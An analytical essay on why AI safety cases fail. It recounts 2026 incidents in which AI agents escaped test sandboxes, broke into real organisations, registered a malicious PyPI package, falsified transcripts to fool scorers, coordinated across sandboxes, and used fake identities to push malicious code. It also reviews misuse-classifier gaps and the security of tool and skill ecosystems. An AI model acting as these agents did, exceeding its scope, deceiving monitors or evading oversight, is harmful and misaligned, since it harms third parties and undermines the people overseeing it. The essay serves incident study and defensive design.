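Alderson, a software engineer, thinks any competent security reviewer would have rejected the sandbox's design, and that the obvious lesson is to run cyber tests on computers with no internet access. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The usual objection, made in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, is that models download packages when they do real work, so training them for real work requires giving up some isolation. This is less of a problem for a fixed test like ExploitGym, where a developer could probably copy in the necessary packages beforehand, than for training, which covers a much wider range of tasks. But agents first reached the internet during training, so taking only the cyber tests offline would have left the original problem in place.

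In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. A safety case for OpenAI's new design should therefore give the virtual machine little weight unless it has been tested against current models. The design could still work, because OpenAI no longer relies on one barrier.

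Even a sandbox with no route to the internet may not keep agents apart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached goals they probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had expected to find a few agents that broke out separately, or several that belonged to one team from the start.

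Green's argument about shared channels applies beyond test environments. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Email and shared documents could likewise carry instructions between different people's personal agents. Harmful instructions could spread this way even if each agent's sandbox worked perfectly.

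If sandboxes can't contain every agent, developers also need agents that are less inclined to misbehave. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Most of those joined in anyway, but a few refused. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. This change seems unlikely to interfere much with testing, since an agent told to stay within its task can still attack the program it was assigned. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents, and a single agent started the message board used in the attack. But the benefit could be larger, because most of the 700 joined only after finding others already at work.

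Monitoring assumes that the record of an agent's actions is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The agents had to set up the deception in plain view and made little effort to hide their reasoning, which is reassuring, but a monitor that reads only the recorded commands could have missed the deception.

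Agents have escaped again since the repairs. Green reports that in September an agent in training at OpenAI reached a chatbot on the internet. This time OpenAI paused further training of the model. Green also notes that Anthropic has found similar incidents of its own.

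## Cyber tests that were thought to be offline

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet mainly by exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that Anthropic didn't know was there. Some of Anthropic's pre-release hacking exercises come from Irregular, a security company that also tests OpenAI's models. In its prompts for these exercises, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines were online, and in 2026 several Claude models used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

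As far as the published accounts show, the premise that the tests were offline was false from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither side knew about the open connection until late July. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* gives a slightly different account, in which the sandboxes had internet access for realism but the companies hadn't fully agreed on how such tests should run. Either way, someone could have discovered the connection by trying to load an outside web page from the test machines.

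OpenAI's models also had internet access by mistake in another Irregular exercise, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Two developers had therefore relied on the same supplier's tests being offline.

### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching its own records for similar cases. By the next day it had found three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in six of them Claude had broken into real systems. Those six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

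All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Four of them used Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same real company. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that this company also used. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's website. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted a user's account.

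Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told the fictional company's new developers to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software, so anyone who registered the name could run code on the developers' machines. To register it, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. It couldn't find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but it eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious package in the hour before PyPI's security software removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

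In the sixth run, an internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The correction is fair to the models, but it makes the testing arrangements look worse, because a weaker model could have used the same connection.

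### The case from January

Anthropic's July review also relied on a closed-world assumption. Anthropic searched only the runs that it believed could have had internet access, and it used an AI agent to identify those runs. The agent missed a batch that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was about to investigate the incidents independently.

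This incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the supplier of this exercise too. The model had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. After trying to quit seven more times, it found a way onto the internet, took over a stranger's system and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

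Anthropic therefore took about six months to notice that the tests were not offline, and about seven months to find the earliest known break-in. During this period, in April, it began a company-wide programme that moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

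After the January case turned up, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the search had found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

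Most of that effort was necessary because Anthropic was looking for the failure in what the models had written. A premise monitor for "this test is offline" could instead count outgoing connections from the test machines, excluding the one to the model itself. Any count above zero would show that the premise was false. With this monitor, Anthropic could have learned that in January, possibly before the model had attacked anyone.

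### A closed world inside the model

Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, which also implied that every system Claude could reach was part of the exercise. Reiter's airline clerk reasons in much the same way about flights that are missing from the database. The inference is reasonable as long as the premise is true, but the models mostly kept the conclusion even after finding evidence against the premise, when they should have withdrawn it.

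When Mythos 5 met the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. One action later, it decided that the internet was simulated. The sites' security certificates were genuine, but it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued them, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. From then on, it explained away new evidence. When security scanners began installing its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

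The research model investigated more thoroughly, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When it found other machines near its dead target, it decided that they were targets for other contestants. Much later it saw the name of a company it knew to be real, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Opus 4.7 recognised the website as a real site with real users in all four runs, and continued each time. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. The early Opus 4.6 reasoned similarly. Both models wrongly assumed that anything they could reach was permitted, whether or not it was real.

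In July Anthropic noticed that of the three models it had then examined, only the newest, the research model, stopped because its target was real. It wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Later replays supported that caution. When Anthropic reran the research model from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions carried the same 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions ($0.945^{12} \approx 0.51$). But if it had already settled on continuing, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

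Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates still, at 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 is an outlier and the rates did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the simulation software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right whenever they concluded that they were in a simulation.

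### From operational failure to biased reasoning

At first Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). On this view, the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what Anthropic had told them. By September Anthropic also attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

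Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had seen, one at a time and out of context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison is partly misleading because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original often didn't address the question. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. If the original trusted that statement, it had good reason to discount signs of a connection. Still, the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so silence explains only some of the difference.

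Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, after editing the preceding output to make it look more real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This behaviour is harder to attribute to a false belief that the target was simulated, because weakening that belief should have changed how often the model went ahead.

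Mythos 5 did respond when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. It gave up that route to PyPI in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Its answers about possible harm also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted that its actions might do real harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Anthropic also found signs of hidden doubt inside the model, but regards those results as weak.

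The same method gives a different result for Opus 4.7. Adding a registration record to show that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already identified the company as real. Adding a banner that forbade access cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read pages. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Telling Opus 4.7 what it was allowed to access would therefore have done more to prevent this attack than giving it more evidence that the company existed.

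Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The Next Web goes further and treats the incidents as a problem with the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four environments. If that were the whole explanation, the same model should have behaved well in tests that somebody else had built.

### The UK test with the internet switched on

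On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, all on practice networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

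In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

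AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools and the tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It knew the agents were online, but wrongly assumed they would use the internet only for their task and leave third parties alone. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models but, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is erosion, and it is hard to date because the judgment could become wrong without any change in the test environment. The harmful actions began on 25 July, and AISI found them within about three days through general security monitoring, not through monitoring designed for the test.

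The case supports Anthropic's later explanation, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even where internet access was planned. It isn't conclusive, because AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, AISI had also written the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it couldn't be solved within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

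### New rules for testers

Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and has adopted them itself. It restarted outside tests on those terms by the end of August. These are the main ones, as Anthropic set them out:

- *Verify the seal.* By default the sandbox has no connection except to the model itself, and testers confirm this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision.
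- *Check that the task is solvable.* Agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a challenge is impossible.
- *State limits as instructions.* The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed. Testers write "You should not access the internet", and avoid "You do not have internet access".
- *Monitor live.* Software that knows the limits of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside those limits, the software alerts a person and ends the run.

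Checking that the test environments were cut off from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, provided that testers checked the right machines. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a check from the machine where it started could have found nothing wrong. Testers need to try to reach the internet from every machine that an agent might take over.

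The rule on solvable tasks addresses a problem these runs shared. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 had both lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had made no progress against its own. But a check before the start wouldn't have helped with a target that shut down after 24 hours, since the runs involved lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A reliable way to quit might help more. In replays where Anthropic gave the research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

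The rule about wording matters because a statement of fact can turn out to be false and leave the model reasoning from a false premise, whereas an instruction to stay off the internet still applies if somebody has left the connection open. It is less certain how long the instruction remains effective. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40% of the time. The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been far back by the later actions. But Anthropic gave these reminders to a model already in the middle of an attack, and an instruction at the start might keep it from beginning one.

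Live monitoring is meant to catch problems that the instructions don't cover. Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on these incidents and found that they reliably caught the behaviour. An older monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated misled it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, commands and results, it flagged about half. A model's reasoning can reveal a great deal, but in this case a monitor that ignored it would have been safer.

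### The October decision

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four groups of further cases from the company's own tests and everyday internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

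*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI had taken the less drastic step of ending open internet access as the default in its cyber tests and requiring anyone who wants it for a particular test to justify it. Anthropic's decision removes the need to trust a model's restraint during a test, but it doesn't address the cases from everyday use, where employees often need an agent that can browse the web.

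An attacker's agent can look up documentation and download new tools, so an offline test may understate what the model could do for an attacker unless the developer copies the useful tools into the sandbox.

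## Misuse safeguards and the people they are assumed to cover

Testers often work with models whose safeguards are off, but customers usually get the same models with safeguards on. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, its safety case depends on those safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case, as opposed to an inability safety case. It needs evidence that the safeguards resist attack. It also needs assumptions about users, above all that the safeguards cover everyone who might misuse the model.

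### Turning effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. To prevent this, the developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. It also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people to report weaknesses.

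The developer first has a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent what a misuser would need. The developer records how long each member takes. Members keep their accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave them little time to attack the other safeguards. The developer instead adds the delay each ban would have caused, which a second team measures separately.

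An uplift model then converts the red team's hours into expected harm. Uplift here means the risk that the assistant adds to what would exist without it. Experts estimate how many people a year will attempt the harm, how long they will persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without AI and with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards slow these people down. If $w$ is the time a person spends on the project itself and $E(w)$ is the time spent getting past the safeguards, then

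$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\big(w + E(w)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(w)$$

Someone who spends one month on the project and two getting past the safeguards is as likely to have succeeded after three months as someone with an unprotected assistant is after one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred people a year attempt some harm, and the red team finds that it takes two days of work to get past the safeguards for each day of useful help.

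| Gives up after | People | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.16 | 2.2 | 0.30 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.14 successes a year (0.30 minus 0.16), and an unprotected one would add about two. The developer multiplies the added successes by the damage from a typical success to get expected harm. If the developer's limit on expected harm is equivalent to 0.25 added successes a year, it can release the safeguarded assistant.

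After release, the red team keeps working and watches for methods that outsiders publish. Suppose it finds one that halves the work of getting past the safeguards, to one day for each day of useful help. People who persist for three months now get a month and a half of useful help, which might give them a 1% chance of success. Those who persist for six months get three months of help, which might give them a 3% chance. The assistant now adds 0.44 successes a year, so the developer has to act.

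Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, starting only when it notices the problem. In one of their simulations, every safeguard suddenly stopped working, and the risk took three months to cross the limit because misusers still needed time to finish their projects. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

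### Who the misusers are supposed to be

The calculation depends on several premises about the people in the table:

- *Skill and money.* They are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and the red team is better at this than they are on average. Expert groups don't appear in the calculation.
- *Persistence.* They need at least two weeks to succeed, and they ask for the same help in the same order as they would without safeguards.
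- *Independence.* A fixed number of people try each year, and one person's success doesn't affect another's. A widely shared way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, could help many people at once and attract others who would not have tried.
- *Time.* The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long the project takes.
- *Coverage.* They all face the safeguards that the red team tested.

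Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions in their uplift model are false, but think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution, for instance by doubling its estimate of the number of attempts. That is harder when the model leaves out the way AI helps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers real misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. An attacker who uses AI to break into fifty companies instead of one still counts as a single attempt in the table, so the developer would have to raise its estimate of the damage as well.

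Coverage has no number in the model at all. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's own policies and the observation that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That leaves out the possibility that the company removes them by mistake. In the example, if just six of the hundred people had a route with no safeguards, the expected number of successes would rise to

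$$0.94 \times 0.30 + 0.06 \times 2.2 \approx 0.41$$

The assistant would then add 0.25 successes a year, the developer's whole allowance, and the red team's results would not change.

### Fifty thousand contractors

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to stop anyone from getting help with biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the argument for the classifiers, which resembles Clymer and colleagues' but is mostly qualitative. Anthropic expected a misuser to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on jailbreaks that work for almost any question. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight harmful questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours each on average.

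Anthropic exempted some customers from the classifiers when their legitimate work required it. It vetted them by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its systems. It thought a misuser was unlikely to get in through an exemption. It also expected the classifiers to stop working only rarely, and would treat any period when they did as somewhat worse than one in which a good jailbreak was publicly available.

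One such period began as soon as Anthropic released the models and lasted eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could ask whatever they liked, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models, an average of roughly 2,700 each.

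Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about, and it thinks a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking for the contractors, which gave them the same exemption as the hand-vetted customers, although nobody at Anthropic had decided to trust them with it. The setting also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

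The coverage premise was false from the start, and Anthropic had a plan that might have exposed it. In 2025 the company committed to keeping an inventory of its models across all the surfaces where people could use them, and to testing whether the safeguards worked equally well on each. One test on a feedback platform could have revealed the gap on the first day. But Anthropic assumed its list of surfaces was complete, and it later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

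The problem could also have been detected without reading any conversations. Some contractors were paid to provoke dangerous answers, and the later review found hundreds of transcripts in which they or other testers had done so, yet these platforms produced no classifier flags for eleven months. An alarm for any platform whose flag count stayed at zero would have been a simple premise monitor. A daily test message that the classifiers should always block would have been better, since it would work even where nobody was attacking the model.

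Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026. The Next Web does not explain how the company found it. An outside tip about contractors misusing the same platforms arrived that month, so Anthropic may have found the gap while investigating the misuse.

### What the review could find

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 more came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

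That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because a malicious contractor would have attracted the least attention in a job that involved asking for dangerous information. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But conversation length is weak evidence, since a contractor could have spread a project over many conversations. Anthropic uses similar reasoning elsewhere. The cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to an attack. A review that scores messages or transcripts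 separately could miss such a pattern.

Anthropic may still be right, since very few people want to build such weapons. But in May 2025 it had argued that its safeguards would obstruct anyone who tried, and it had no such argument for these 50,000 people. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes other similar gaps more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern, and says that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

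### Choosing the users

A developer can also make its assumptions about users safer by choosing its users. Anthropic (2026) outlined this approach on its policy page in October 2024. Before relaxing safeguards for a partner, the company would assess how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use would be. This vetting would serve as a "compensating control" for the missing safeguards.

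Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

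In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more partners, bringing the total to around 200. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that the programme then spanned more than 15 countries, and that new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. This shows how much a partner needs the model, but not how well the partner will control access to it, so the safety argument depends on the security requirements for that.

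Later releases separated the two approaches more clearly. According to the cybersecurity commentary, Claude Fable 5, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has broader classifiers. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards, so its safety case has to rely much more on who is using it. In August, Anthropic was still developing safe practices for Mythos 5 partners to match those it had already asked outside testers to follow.

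The group of users has shrunk as well as grown. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page includes notices that Mythos 5 became unavailable and that Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations, with the US government's approval. Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, organisations apply for access through their account team at Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and vetted cyberdefenders have a separate route.

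OpenAI's trusted-access programme focuses more on individual users. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its safeguards included checking the identity of people who often used the model's riskier abilities. In Clymer and colleagues' argument, the main purpose of identity checks is to make bans effective, since a banned user who has to prove who they are can't easily open another account. An identity check doesn't reveal what somebody intends, so it works best alongside monitoring that detects misuse.

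### Access that nobody approved

The restricted release of Mythos Preview had a gap almost immediately. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that this route was open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without biology classifiers that could block misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't obtain the model's weights or any customer data.

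The partner list was accurate throughout, so checking it every day would have revealed nothing. The important premise was that only people at the listed organisations could reach the model. A premise monitor for this would compare every key that can call the model, including keys for systems that Anthropic's suppliers run, with the list of approved users.

Adding partners also makes it more likely that access will leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a key, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The cybersecurity commentary reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised customer accounts or keys against the customers themselves, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Vetted partners therefore still need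 monitoring, and this kind of monitoring is difficult for partners with especially strict privacy rules.

Vetting also addresses only harm that users intend. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, yet Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's July tests.

### When misusers can go elsewhere

Even perfect vetting and classifiers can prevent misuse only of the developer's own model. Someone who gives up on misusing it may turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That model's developer can't ban users or update the copies they have, and users can remove many of the safeguards.

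In the worked example, the hundred people have no such alternative. If a free, unprotected model of equal ability became available, all of them could use it, and an expected 2.2 would succeed each year whatever the developer did. The developer's assistant would then add no risk compared with a world without it. Its safety case would be easier to make, even though the safeguards no longer prevented anything.

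In its 2025 argument, Anthropic measured added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. This fixed baseline prevents a developer from claiming that its model has become safer because the rest of the world has become more dangerous, but it can't be used to measure how much good the safeguards still do. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated both the total risk and the part that its models add to what others already make possible, a choice that Mowshowitz welcomes.

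In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the same delay applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open-weight models would have caught up with it in October or November. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports a roughly similar timeline from Anthropic, which warned in June that competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months without comparable safety measures. One cybersecurity commentator thought in August that an open model, GLM 5.3, was already as capable as Mythos 5, but Epoch AI's later estimate suggests this was premature.

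An average delay is only a rough guide to the delay for any one ability, and tests that have become too easy can hide large differences between models. A developer that relies on this premise should therefore run its hardest tests on each major open-weight model as it comes out. The trigger could be the first open-weight model to reach the score at which the developer decided to restrict its own model.

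Leaks from the developer can also bring the alternative sooner. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, and the copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic treats an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and noticeably improves the copy's high-risk abilities. It describes its defences against deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust". Mowshowitz thinks distillation is the most worrying thing the contractors could have done with their access to Mythos Preview. Restricting access can also make stealing the weights more attractive, because attackers then have fewer other ways to get the model.

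If the premise fails, nothing a developer does to its own model can restore it. Restricted release can give the partners time, but they have to use it. According to The Next Web, Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Software maintainers would have to fix about 55 a day to repair that many within six months.

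## Agents that gain tools and memory after approval

Vetting controls who can use a model, but a vetted customer can still connect it to a new tool the same day. An agent may also start with an empty memory and have hundreds of notes a month later. Either way, the agent in use is no longer the one described in the safety case, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

### How an agent connects to a tool

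Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on MCP's security risks, describes how the protocol works. The application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to one or more servers, programs that offer tools. Each server sends the host the names of its tools with plain-language descriptions, and the host adds these to the text that the model reads. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model.

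In applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool list comes from servers and isn't part of the model. According to *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), servers can report changes to that list during a session. Applications differ in whether a person has to approve each tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that NextChat runs tools without asking, while ChatMCP waits for approval.

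No developer could test a model in advance with every available tool. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and judged more than half to be abandoned or of little value. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. The two counts aren't comparable, since one project can offer many tools.

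### What users add

Users choose which skills to add to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Skills are mostly written instructions for using the agent's existing access to files, commands and the web. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that a skill adds abilities without changing the core program, so checking only the program's version would not reveal the change.

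*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured ClawHub, the public registry where people share these skills. It had 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, a net gain of almost 350 a day over 91 days. About 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 58% contained signs of running shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system), and 57% contained signs of network access. These figures come from matches in the text and don't show what a skill does in use. What a skill can do also depends on what the computer's owner lets the agent reach.

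On 1 February 2026 Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, with 335 coming from a single campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. The next day *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of actively malicious skills, detected within days. VirusTotal found that attackers were using skills that looked like helpful automation to steal data and take remote control of computers.

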